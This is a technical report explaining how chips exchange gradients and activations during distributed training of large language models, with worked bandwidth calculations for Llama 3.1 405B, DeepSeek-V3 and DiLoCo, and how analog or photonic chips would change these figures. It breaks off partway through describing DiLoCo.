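# Does training a frontier AI model need the same communication between chips whether they compute digitally, in analog or with light?

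## What chips exchange when a model is trained on many of them

Training a large AI model takes many chips, often thousands, which pass data to one another throughout the run. Nearly all of them are digital, meaning they represent numbers as bits and do arithmetic with transistors that switch on and off. Researchers and a few companies are developing chips that multiply numbers using electrical currents or beams of light, mostly in the hope of saving energy. The physical means by which a chip does its arithmetic (digital logic, analog electronics or light) is its compute substrate. A new substrate changes what happens inside the chip. Whether it would also change the traffic between chips depends on what data they exchange during the training step, a procedure that a run repeats many thousands of times.

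### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that traces how text becomes network traffic, divides each training step into four phases.

In the forward pass, the model turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a batch of text into a vector, a row of some hundreds to several thousand numbers. Each layer transforms these vectors and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token at every position, and comparing the predictions with the real text gives an error. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and calculates, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. These numbers,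 one per parameter, make up the gradient. The backward pass also sends the gradients of the activations from layer to layer, and these have the same dimensions as the activations. A chip's memory rarely has room for a whole batch, so the chip usually repeats both passes on successive portions and, in the third phase, adds up the gradients. In the last phase, the update, an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

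A small model can be trained on one chip without any communication between chips, but a large model needs too much memory and time. At two bytes per number, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, and Avesani and colleagues estimate that training needs four to ten times as much memory in total as the model itself. They also estimate, using a scaling they acknowledge is crude, that even a model of 1.3 billion parameters would need more than three years to process a trillion tokens on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the digital chip that most AI developers use. Developers therefore divide the work among many devices. A device is one accelerator chip or package that exchanges data with others over external links. The interconnect is the links and network that join the devices.

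### Three ways to divide the work

To count the traffic, suppose four devices train a toy model with eight layers and 100 million parameters. The model represents each token as a vector of 1,000 numbers and stores every number in two bytes. Each step covers 40 sequences of 1,000 tokens, or 40,000 tokens (real runs use roughly one to ten million). The gradient then takes up 200 megabytes (MB), and each layer outputs 80 MB of activations.

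Under data parallelism, each of the four devices holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes ten of the 40 sequences, so each computes a different gradient. If each device applied its own gradient, the replicas would diverge, so the devices first average their gradients and all make the same update. They compute the average with an all-reduce, an operation that sums numbers held on many devices and gives every device the total.

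Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026) work through an all-reduce on four devices symbolically in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*. In a numerical version, the devices start with the lists (1, 2, 0, 4), (3, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 3). In the first half of the operation, they pass single entries around a ring, adding as they go, until the first device holds the total of the first entries, 6, and the others hold the totals of the second, third and fourth entries, 4, 4 and 8. In the second half, they pass these totals around the ring until every device has (6, 4, 4, 8). Each device sends three entries in each half, or six in total, compared with twelve if it sent its whole list to the other three. In general, a device in a ring of N sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the list, which stays below twice the list's size however many devices join. For the toy model,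 each device sends 300 MB per step.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different devices, here two layers on each, so no device needs the whole gradient. Each device sends 80 MB of activations to the next device during the forward pass and 80 MB of activation gradients to the previous one during the backward pass. The two middle devices therefore send 160 MB per step, while the two at the ends send 80 MB. Because later devices must wait for earlier ones to finish, engineers split the batch into smaller pieces and feed them through one after another. This shortens the wait without changing the total number of bytes sent.

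Tensor parallelism splits the weights within each layer across devices. A layer mainly multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of weights, and every number in the result is a sum of products. If four devices each hold a quarter of the weights, each can compute only a quarter of that sum, and they have to add their partial results before the calculation can continue. Avesani and colleagues give the standard count as two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over a full set of activations. For eight layers that makes 32 all-reduces of 80 MB, and each device sends 3,840 MB per step, about thirteen times as much as in data parallelism with the same model, text and chips.

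Avesani and colleagues did similar calculations for a model of about 128 million parameters, based on OpenAI's GPT-2. Data parallelism needs one 256 MB all-reduce per update, while tensor parallelism over eight devices needs a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass, so the two differ even more in timing than in size. These figures are calculated from tensor sizes and layer times, and the tutorial's timeline of the three patterns together is an illustration, not a trace of a running cluster. The sizes are hard to dispute, though, because they follow from arithmetic.

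Large training runs combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) showed how in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of the chips' theoretical peak. Tensor parallelism usually stays among neighbouring devices with very fast links, while pipeline and data parallelism can cross the slower network between machines. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, add another exchange in which every device sends different data to every other.

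### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Communication volume is the number of bytes a device must send per training step, such as the 300 MB above. Bandwidth demand is the number of bytes per second it must send so that communication does not hold up computation. Communication ratio is the number of bytes it sends per arithmetic operation. People use "how much communication" for any of the three, but one can change while the others stay the same.

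Quantifying the last two requires an estimate of the arithmetic. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass and about twice as many operations in the backward pass, or roughly six in total. For the toy model, that makes 24 trillion operations per step, or six trillion per device. Suppose each device performs ten trillion operations per second and can send data while it computes. The table shows what happens under data parallelism when the chips, the amount of text or the model changes.

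| System, with four devices | Step time | Communication volume | Bandwidth demand | Communication ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.6 s | 300 MB | 0.5 GB/s | 50 bytes per million operations |
| Toy model, chips ten times faster | 0.06 s | 300 MB | 5 GB/s | 50 bytes per million operations |
| Toy model, chips ten times faster, ten times the text per step | 0.6 s | 300 MB | 0.5 GB/s | 5 bytes per million operations |
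| Model twice as large, original chips | 1.2 s | 600 MB | 0.5 GB/s | 50 bytes per million operations |

Making the chips ten times faster doesn't change the volume or the ratio, but it multiplies the bandwidth demand by ten. This matters for analog and photonic hardware because speed is one of the things its developers promise. If the faster chips process ten times as much text per step, the bandwidth demand returns to its original level and the ratio falls to a tenth. A cap of 0.5 gigabytes per second would therefore leave that system running at full speed, even though it does ten times as much computing per second as the original. However, Amer and colleagues note that beyond a critical batch size, more data per step brings diminishing returns and can even harm training.

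The bandwidth figures are averages over a whole step, but real traffic is uneven. Avesani and colleagues cite work on production networks that found millisecond bursts in which devices send as fast as the link allows, with little or no traffic in between. A link that only just matches the average will delay the computation whenever the devices cannot send and compute at the same time. The next section gives the formulas for these quantities and calculates them for a real digital run.

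### Three compute substrates

Digital chips, such as GPUs and Google's tensor processing units, represent numbers as patterns of bits, which can be copied exactly. They keep most of their data in memory that is separate from the arithmetic circuits, and moving data between the two takes a lot of energy. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) reports that for many modern workloads the energy spent per byte moved can exceed the energy spent per operation. Much of this movement happens inside a device and is separate from the exchange of gradients and activations between devices, although writers often call both "data movement".

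An analog in-memory core avoids much of the data movement inside a chip because it multiplies where it stores the weights. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, a grid of wires called a crossbar with a small component at each crossing whose electrical conductance represents one weight. The circuit applies the input numbers as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each component equals voltage times conductance, and by Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on one wire add up. With conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 1 and 4, the wire carries 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 units of current. All the output wires produce their sums at the same time. Subtracting the current of a reference grid allows negative weights, and driving the grid in the other direction gives the multiplication for the backward pass. Analog cores are less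 precise because the currents are noisy, the conductances have a limited range, and the pulses that change a weight do so in coarse, uneven steps. Wu and colleagues therefore left the gradient and the optimizer to digital circuits. They tested the design in simulation on models of up to 123 million parameters, and its error stayed above that of ordinary digital training.

A photonic core does the same kind of multiplication with light. In one common scheme, the brightness of a beam represents an input, the fraction of light that an element on the chip lets through represents the weight, and a detector adds the beams that reach it. Different colours can share one channel, so many multiplications can run at once. According to Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, the light does the multiplying as it passes through, and the core uses energy mainly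 at the inputs and outputs. Working examples are still small. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built an optical crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs, which runs models that are already trained but does not train them. The American company Lightmatter has a larger processor, which by its own account in *A New Kind of Computer* combines about a million photonic components with 50 billion transistors in one package. Light does the matrix multiplication, and conventional electronics handle control and memory.

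### Converters and the digital boundary

Those transistors are there partly to convert data between digital and analog form. The data in memory is digital, but the core works on voltages or light, so a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns stored numbers into signals, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the results back into bits. Both have a fixed range and a fixed number of steps. For example, an ADC that covers −1 to 1 in eight steps of 0.25 records 0.3 as 0.25, and records 1.4 as 1, the top of its range. The ADC's output is an ordinary digital number with some error in it, so a network can carry it like any other.

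Converters use a lot of power and chip area. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power rises in proportion to the number of conversions per second and doubles with each additional bit of resolution. They conclude that conversion and the encoding of data into light will dominate a photonic system's energy use unless each conversion serves many operations. *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that signal conversion takes up more than half the chip area of Lightening-Transformer, a leading photonic design. That design saves space by giving each 32-by-32 array a single analog-to-digital converter, but its photonic parts then sit idle while they wait for conversions. Designers therefore have strong reasons to convert less often, and one way would be to send a signal off the chip before converting it back into bits.

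In this report, a device has a digital boundary if everything leaving it is digital data, whatever happens inside. Several current designs meet this condition. The chip in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* has a DAC and an ADC inside each analog core and moves data between cores over a digital bus, so the conversion takes place well before the chip's edge. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) describes a layout in which digital circuits sit next to the analog ones and do the steps that a crossbar handles badly. An optical cable between two GPUs also meets this condition, because it carries bits as light pulses. An analog link would not meet it, because the signal on the wire or fibre would carry the values directly, with no converter at the sender's edge to turn them into bits.

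The estimates that Avesani and colleagues give for each payload depend on the number of parameters, the number of tokens, the length of the vectors and the bytes per number, not on how the chip multiplies. By those estimates, four photonic devices training the toy model under data parallelism would send the same 300 MB each. But engineers choose several of those inputs to suit the hardware. A low-precision core might work with fewer bytes per number, and a faster one might need fewer devices. Data parallelism also assumes identical replicas, which are easy to keep when weights are stored as bits and much harder when they are stored as conductances set by noisy pulses.

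The other question is whether traffic enters and leaves the chip as digital data, and its answer can differ from the answer to the first. Two devices could exchange the same activations as a digital pair, but over an analog link. "Bytes per second" would then have no obvious meaning, because a continuous signal does not come with a fixed number of bits.

Both answers would matter to a regulator because links between chips have a rated speed that inspectors could measure or governments could cap, whatever kind of chip they join. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists physical limits on chip-to-chip networking among the ways to enforce a ceiling on computing power. Such a limit works as intended only if large training runs need traffic between chips and that traffic takes a form the limit covers.

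## Llama 3.1 405B: the bandwidth one digital run needed, and what faster chips would change

To calculate the traffic in a real training run, we need to know how its developers divided the work among the chips, which they seldom publish in full. Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports on leading models often omit the parallelisation strategy, chip placement and network design. An exception is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta describes how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. The paper gives enough detail to calculate how much data each chip had to send.

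### The layout and the length of a step

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with eight in each server. The eight GPUs in a server split every layer between them by tensor parallelism. Sixteen servers formed a pipeline, with most holding eight each of the model's 126 layers. These 128 GPUs held one replica of the model, and the cluster held 128 replicas. In each step, a replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, and the whole cluster processed 16.8 million.

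The model had to be divided among chips because it would not fit in the memory of one. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind researchers' online book *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), allows ten bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state. For 405 billion parameters that is about four terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The activations take up far more. In @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency*, Meta's engineers put the total for model and activations at over 700 terabytes, enough to fill almost 9,000 H100s.

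Each GPU sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, 41% of its theoretical peak. At six operations per parameter per token, a training step takes 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, which each GPU completes in 6.2 seconds. At that pace, the full training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 67 days, which fits the engineers' statement that training lasted months.

### Bytes per operation

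Let b be the bytes per number, d the model's width (the length of a token's vector), L the number of layers and P the number of parameters. Each replica reads T tokens per step and is split into s pipeline stages, with g devices sharing each layer. It performs 6PT operations per step, or 6PT/(gs) on each of its g × s devices.

Each device holds P/(gs) of the parameters and has to average that part of the gradient with its counterparts in the other replicas. In an all-reduce, it sends almost twice the size of that part. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that devices cannot do better if they do the adding themselves, because N devices need at least N − 1 messages to combine the partial sums and another N − 1 to give every device the total. Each device therefore sends about 2bP/(gs) bytes per step. Dividing by its operations gives a communication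 ratio of b/(3T). The model size and the number of devices in a replica cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the size of each number and the amount of text processed between exchanges.

Meta did most of its arithmetic in two-byte numbers but exchanged gradients in four-byte numbers because the extra precision helped training converge. With b = 4 and T = 131,072, the ratio is 10 bytes per million operations.

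Tensor parallelism moves activations instead. The activations for one replica's text take up bTd bytes, and each layer needs four all-reduces over them, so a device sends about 8bTd bytes per layer. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the attention part, which lets tokens use information from one another, and 8d² in the feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. (Llama's layers divide them differently but total 11.9d².) Each device performs 72d²T/g operations per layer, so it sends bg/(9d) bytes per operation, regardless of T. With two-byte numbers, eight devices and a width of 16,384, that is 109 bytes per million operations.

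At a boundary between two pipeline stages, bTd bytes of activations cross in the forward pass, and as many bytes of activation gradients return in the backward pass. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) also counts two transfers per boundary. Each of the s stages performs 6PT/s operations, so the ratio of bytes to operations is 2dbs/(6P), or 0.43 bytes per million operations.

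| Traffic | Bytes sent per step | Ratio | Llama 3.1 405B, per million operations | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, per device | 25 GB | b/(3T) | 10 bytes | 4.1 GB/s |
| Tensor parallelism, per device | 271 GB | bg/(9d) | 109 bytes | 43 GB/s |
| Pipeline, per boundary | 8.6 GB | 2dbs/(6P) | 0.43 bytes | 1.4 GB/s |

Each figure in the last column is the ratio multiplied by the sender's speed, which is 400 trillion operations per second for one GPU and eight times that for the server that forms a pipeline stage.

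These figures are calculated from the published layout, not measured from the run's traffic. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues, 2024) reports traffic logged while training models of 19 million to 13 billion parameters on the American supercomputer Frontier. The logged volumes for data parallelism agreed well with the formula of roughly two numbers sent per parameter.

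### How firm the three bandwidths are

The gradient figure depends the most on details. Meta also spread the weights across replicas, a scheme known as fully sharded data parallelism, so each device sends gradients to be summed and receives updated weights. If the weights were sent as two-byte numbers, the average falls from 4.1 to about 3 GB/s. Switches that do the adding inside the network could in theory almost halve the traffic, but *How to Think About GPUs*, another chapter of the Google DeepMind book, reports a gain of only about 30% in practice. The figure could rise by much more than these changes would lower it if devices had to collect the weights again for each portion of the batch instead of once per step, because the weight traffic would multiply.

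The tensor figure is based on a rounded all-reduce factor of two. With eight devices the exact factor is 1.75, which gives 38 GB/s. The number of all-reduces per layer also varies between systems. Anthony and colleagues count six because their models discard activations to save memory and recalculate them in the backward pass. Meta avoided this for sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the right count here is four. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a layer whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, which needs only two.

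The 1.4 GB/s at a pipeline boundary covers both directions and assumes that the eight GPUs on each side split the activations. If each GPU sent its counterpart a full copy, the traffic would be eight times as large, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a way to avoid this. Meta also used an interleaved schedule, in which text passes through the same servers more than once because each server holds several separate groups of layers. With two groups per server, as in the paper's illustration, the boundary would carry about 2.8 GB/s. Even then the pipeline needs little bandwidth on average, but individual transfers are large. The formula in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives 268 MB for the activations of one 8,192-token sequence of this model.

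These figures are all averages over the 6.2-second step. If the gradient exchange can use only a fraction f of the step, it needs 4.1/f GB/s. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, so sending gradients only during that pass requires about 6.1 GB/s. Sending them in a quarter of the step would require 16 GB/s, and in a tenth, 41 GB/s.

Sources disagree about which fraction applies. *How to Think About GPUs* argues that pipelining leaves little time, because a device cannot start averaging its gradients until the last part of the batch has finished its backward pass through that device's stage. Meta's engineers class data parallelism among the methods that tolerate slow networks, since devices can fetch weights ahead of time and exchange gradients in the background. The H100s had network links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so sending the 25 GB would take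 at least half a second, or 8% of the step. The bandwidth needed was therefore between 4 and 50 GB/s, and the published layout does not narrow that range.

Tensor traffic is harder to overlap with computation because, according to @Scale, the next multiplication has to wait for it. Meta kept this traffic inside the server, where each H100 can send 450 GB/s in theory and about 370 GB/s in practice. There, the exchange takes up roughly a tenth of the step. Over the 50 GB/s network, it would have taken almost five seconds.

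Meta's pods held 3,072 GPUs each, enough for 24 whole replicas of the model. The links leaving a pod could carry only a seventh of what its GPUs could send together, or about 7 GB/s per GPU if all of them sent data out at once. If the scheduler kept each replica inside one pod, as the engineers' placement rules suggest, the gradient exchange was the only regular training traffic between pods.

### Links and clusters since 2024

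NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with others in its rack, counting both directions, and 1.6 terabits per second with other racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Both figures are four times those of the H100, which Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The faster links now join 72 GPUs, up from eight. Clusters have grown too. NVIDIA is working on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 1.7 times as many GPUs as Meta used. The chip count understates the growth because each GPU also does more. NVIDIA claims that training on Rubin takes a quarter as many GPUs as on Blackwell, the previous generation.

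Digital hardware already has the problem of computing speed growing faster than the links between chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists training speed in a low-precision format rising from 10 to 35 quadrillion operations per second between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, while the links within the rack doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 terabytes per second. Between the H100 and the earlier B200, speed rose 2.25 times, but the bandwidth out of an eight-GPU server did not change. As a result, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, the text each GPU must process per step under data parallelism to avoid waiting on the network rose from 2,475 to 5,625 tokens.

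### What the hardware can alter

The ratios, like the byte counts for the toy model, include no term for how the core physically computes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built their own model around GPUs but consider it broadly applicable to other accelerators and even to groups of them. However, the formulas assume that every device computes ordinary gradients and that the replicas hold identical weights and synchronise at every step. Some methods synchronise only rarely, and replicas on analog devices may not hold identical weights if those weights are hard to copy. Mixture-of-experts models also add traffic that the formulas do not count.

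The most obvious input that a new substrate could still change is b, the number of bytes per number sent. A converter that produces one-byte numbers would halve the tensor traffic per operation, compared with Llama's two-byte activations. But it may not reduce the bandwidth the links need. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of Google's tensor processing units, which calculate twice as fast at one byte, so the bytes per second stay the same. The precision of the arithmetic also doesn't determine how many bytes a gradient needs, since Meta used four bytes per gradient on hardware that was calculating in two.

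The number of devices that share a layer, g, depends largely on how much memory each device has and how fast its nearest links are. A device with as much memory as eight H100s could handle Llama's whole tensor-parallel group, and the group's traffic would stay inside the device. Devices with little memory would need a larger g. The ratio bg/(9d) rises in proportion to g only while engineers slice the weight matrices in one direction. For large groups, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find it better to slice them in both directions, and the traffic per operation then grows with the square root of g.

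T is the batch divided by the number of replicas, so it depends on how many devices the developer uses, and indirectly on how fast they are. Meta's paper also gives the layout for training the same model on 8,192 GPUs. The same total batch was split among 64 replicas, so each processed twice as much text as on the larger cluster, and each GPU sustained 430 trillion operations per second. The gradient formula gives 2.2 GB/s per GPU for this layout, against 4.1 GB/s on the larger cluster. Doubling the number of devices therefore nearly doubled the gradient bandwidth each one needed, with the same chips and model.

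If each of the 16,384 GPUs had somehow held its own replica, T would have been only 1,024 tokens, and the gradient exchange would have needed over 500 GB/s per GPU. A larger batch would reduce this, but only up to the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this size grows with about the sixth root of the total computation used in a run, so ten times the computation would allow a batch only about 1.5 times as large. Their estimate is rough because it relies on a conjecture about noise in the gradient.

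### Replacing the chips

Suppose Meta replaced its GPUs with analog or photonic devices that sustain 4,000 trillion operations per second, ten times the GPUs' rate, with the same memory and number formats. The model and total batch size stay the same. The table gives average bandwidths, so the point about tighter time budgets applies to every row.

| Devices | Tokens per replica | Step time | Gradients, per device | Tensor parallelism, per device | Pipeline, per boundary |
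|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 131,072 | 6.2 s | 4.1 GB/s | 43 GB/s | 1.4 GB/s |
| Same number, ten times faster | 131,072 | 0.62 s | 41 GB/s | 434 GB/s | 14 GB/s |
| A tenth as many, ten times faster | 1.3 million | 6.2 s | 4.1 GB/s | 434 GB/s | 14 GB/s |
| An eighth as many, eight times faster, eight times the memory | 131,072 | 6.2 s | 33 GB/s | none | 1.4 GB/s |

If Meta used the same number of devices but each was ten times faster, every bandwidth demand would rise tenfold, as in the toy model, and the run could not reach full speed on the H100's links. Tensor parallelism would need an average of 434 GB/s from a link rated at 450, and because this traffic blocks computation, the devices would spend roughly as long waiting as calculating. How To Scale Your Model gives a rule for this limit: the number of devices sharing a layer must stay below the inner width of the feed-forward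 part times the link's bandwidth, divided by the chip's speed. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, the limit is about 24 devices. With chips ten times faster on the same links, it drops to two, too few for eight-way tensor parallelism.

A tenth as many devices, each ten times faster, do the same total work per second as before. Memory per device has not changed, so a replica still needs 128 devices and only about 13 replicas fit. Each replica processes ten times as much text per step, in successive portions so that the activations still fit in memory. Each device sends a gradient of the same size as in the original run, and the step takes as long, so gradient bandwidth per device stays at 4.1 GB/s. Tensor and pipeline traffic grow with the amount of text each device handles, so both need ten times the bandwidth. A smaller cluster of faster devices would therefore strain the short links inside a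 server much more than the long ones between replicas.

The last row assumes devices with enough speed and memory for one to replace a whole eight-GPU server. This reverses the pattern in the earlier rows, because the tensor exchange no longer crosses external links. Each device sends the gradients that the eight GPUs used to send together. An inspector who measured only the traffic leaving each device would see it fall from about 47 GB/s per H100 to about 34 GB/s per new device, even though the new device does eight times the work.

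Of the three quantities, only bandwidth demand depends on chip speed. Communication volume and communication ratio changed in the last two rows because the replicas processed more text or spanned fewer devices, and a developer could make either change with slow chips. An analog or photonic run with the same layout and number formats as a digital run therefore has the same communication ratios, but its bandwidth demand must be recalculated for the speed of its devices.

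## DeepSeek-V3 and DiLoCo: needing less communication on the same digital chips

The Llama calculation kept the training method fixed and varied the chips. Two groups of engineers have instead changed the method and kept ordinary digital chips, so the changes in traffic come from the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a large model on GPUs with slow links by changing the model, the number formats and the order of work. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, which lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange anything.

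### The traffic between experts

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links to comply with United States export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in one server, as 400 GB/s on the H800 and 900 GB/s on the H100, counting both directions. An H800 can therefore send 200 GB/s to the other GPUs in its server in theory, and about 160 GB/s in practice. Its 50 GB/s connection to other servers was as fast as that of Meta's H100s.

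DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers contain 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and uses eight of them. A token therefore passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and training on it takes about 250 billion operations. Zhao and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3.1 405B at 2,448 billion.

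This saves arithmetic but requires a new kind of communication between GPUs. DeepSeek placed the 256 experts of each layer on 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. A token's vector starts on one of these GPUs, but most of its eight experts are on others. In an exchange called the dispatch, each GPU sends its tokens' vectors to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. In a second exchange, the combine, the original GPU receives the sum of the experts' results. Any GPU may have tokens for any other, so engineers call this all-to-all communication. The backward pass repeats both exchanges for the activation gradients.

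DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers by sending each vector to a server only once. Suppose a token needs two experts on each of four servers. The sender transmits four copies over the network, and a GPU in each receiving server forwards the vector over NVLink to the GPUs with the right experts. This would save nothing if the eight experts were on eight different servers, so DeepSeek designed the model to let each token choose experts on at most four servers.

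The published layout is detailed enough to calculate the traffic. DeepSeek sent each vector of 7,168 numbers to the experts at one byte per number and returned the results at two. With four destination servers, a token causes up to 4 × 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 86 kilobytes, of network traffic per layer in the forward pass and the same in the backward pass. A step covered 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so over 58 layers and 2,048 GPUs, each GPU sends up to 307 GB across the network per step. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per step, which gives an average of about 15 GB/s. Inside the server, NVLink carries one copy for each expert instead of one for each server, so it carries up to eight copies per token, or about 31 GB/s.

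| | Llama 3.1 405B on H100s | DeepSeek-V3 on H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,400 billion | 250 billion |
| Speed each GPU sustained | 400 trillion operations per second | 385 trillion operations per second |
| Main traffic inside the server, per GPU | 43 GB/s (tensor parallelism) | up to 31 GB/s (experts) |
| Main traffic between servers, per GPU | 4.1 GB/s (gradients) | up to 15 GB/s (experts) |
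| Both together, per million operations | 119 bytes | up to 120 bytes |

The DeepSeek figures are upper limits, because some tokens choose experts on fewer than four servers or on their own server. They leave out gradients and pipeline transfers, which add comparatively little. With those caveats, the ratio of communication to arithmetic is about the same for both models. DeepSeek-V3 needed roughly a tenth of the communication per token because it needed a tenth of the arithmetic. It also sent more of its traffic over the network between servers, where Meta sent little, and less over NVLink, where the H800 had lost connections.

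### Smaller numbers and overlapping work

DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in eight-bit floating-point numbers, which take up one byte instead of two. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so engineers usually scale a whole matrix until its largest entry fits. A single extreme value then pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled activations in groups of 128 and weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme value affected only its own group or block. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up eight-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, it moved the running sums into four-byte numbers after every 128 products. In trial runs with models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss (the error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with two-byte numbers.

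DeepSeek cut the expert traffic by only a quarter, because it sent the dispatch in one byte per number, half the usual size, but kept the combine at two bytes to protect accuracy. It also kept the gradients of the weights in four-byte numbers, as Meta did. Zhao and colleagues tested another format, with logarithmically spaced values. At eight bits, models of about seven billion parameters trained more accurately with it than with the standard eight-bit formats, and at ten bits it roughly matched two-byte numbers. DeepSeek didn't use it because converting numbers to and from this format on the H800 could have made the exchange 50% to 100% slower. A chip with a circuit for the conversion could therefore send fewer bytes per number, whether or not its arithmetic was digital.

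DeepSeek estimated that the expert traffic would take about as long as the computation, so a GPU that alternated between them would spend about half its time communicating. To overlap the two, DeepSeek used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which feeds pieces of the batch in from both ends so that each GPU always has one piece going forward and one going backward. The GPU computes on one piece while it sends and receives the vectors of the other. Each GPU has to store two sets of parameters for this, but DeepSeek reports that almost all communication took place during computation.

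Overlapping can only hide communication that takes no longer than the computation. DeepSeek notes that its method will work for larger models as long as the ratio of communication to computation stays constant. Zhao and colleagues assume 40 GB/s of usable network bandwidth per GPU, so 307 GB takes 7.7 seconds, well within a step of 19.9 seconds. DeepSeek's own estimate, that the two take equally long, is higher, perhaps because it includes forwarding inside the servers and the delay in starting each transfer. As in the Llama run, a chip ten times as fast would need ten times the bandwidth to keep up, here up to 154 GB/s between servers. An analog or photonic chip that fast with H800 links would therefore spend most of its time waiting, despite DeepSeek's improvements.

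### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

Pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns from text, took 2.664 million of the full training's 2.788 million GPU-hours. At 250 billion operations per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training required about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Llama run. Each H800 sustained 39% of its theoretical peak, while Meta's H100s reached 41%, so the weaker links seem to have slowed the chips very little.

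That comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, because both percentages are measured against the peak speed for two-byte numbers. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in one-byte numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast, and it reached only about a fifth of the one-byte peak. The links are only part of the reason. Some operations stayed in larger formats, and each GPU spent two seconds of every step waiting for other pipeline stages.

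DeepSeek names several drawbacks. It avoided tensor parallelism during training because the method is inefficient with so little NVLink bandwidth, and it could do so only after cutting memory use. It set aside up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each GPU (15%) to forward data, add up results and convert formats. The four-server limit restricted the model's choice of experts and made the software more complicated. Some of these drawbacks would have remained on H100s, because the experts would still have been on many servers.

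DeepSeek describes these costs as hardware and engineering costs, not in GPU-hours, so its papers don't show how much cheaper the run would have been with full-speed links. The number of chips may have been a tighter constraint than link speed. Zhao and colleagues say their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over 2,000.

### DiLoCo: one exchange every few hundred steps

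DeepSeek still exchanged data within every step. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, removes most of the exchanges between replicas. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which many separate machines train on their own data and occasionally merge their models. The chips form several groups, each with a full replica of the model, and one round works as follows:

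1. All groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the text for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer, and has no contact with the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is the outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the starting weights, and every group begins the next round with the result.

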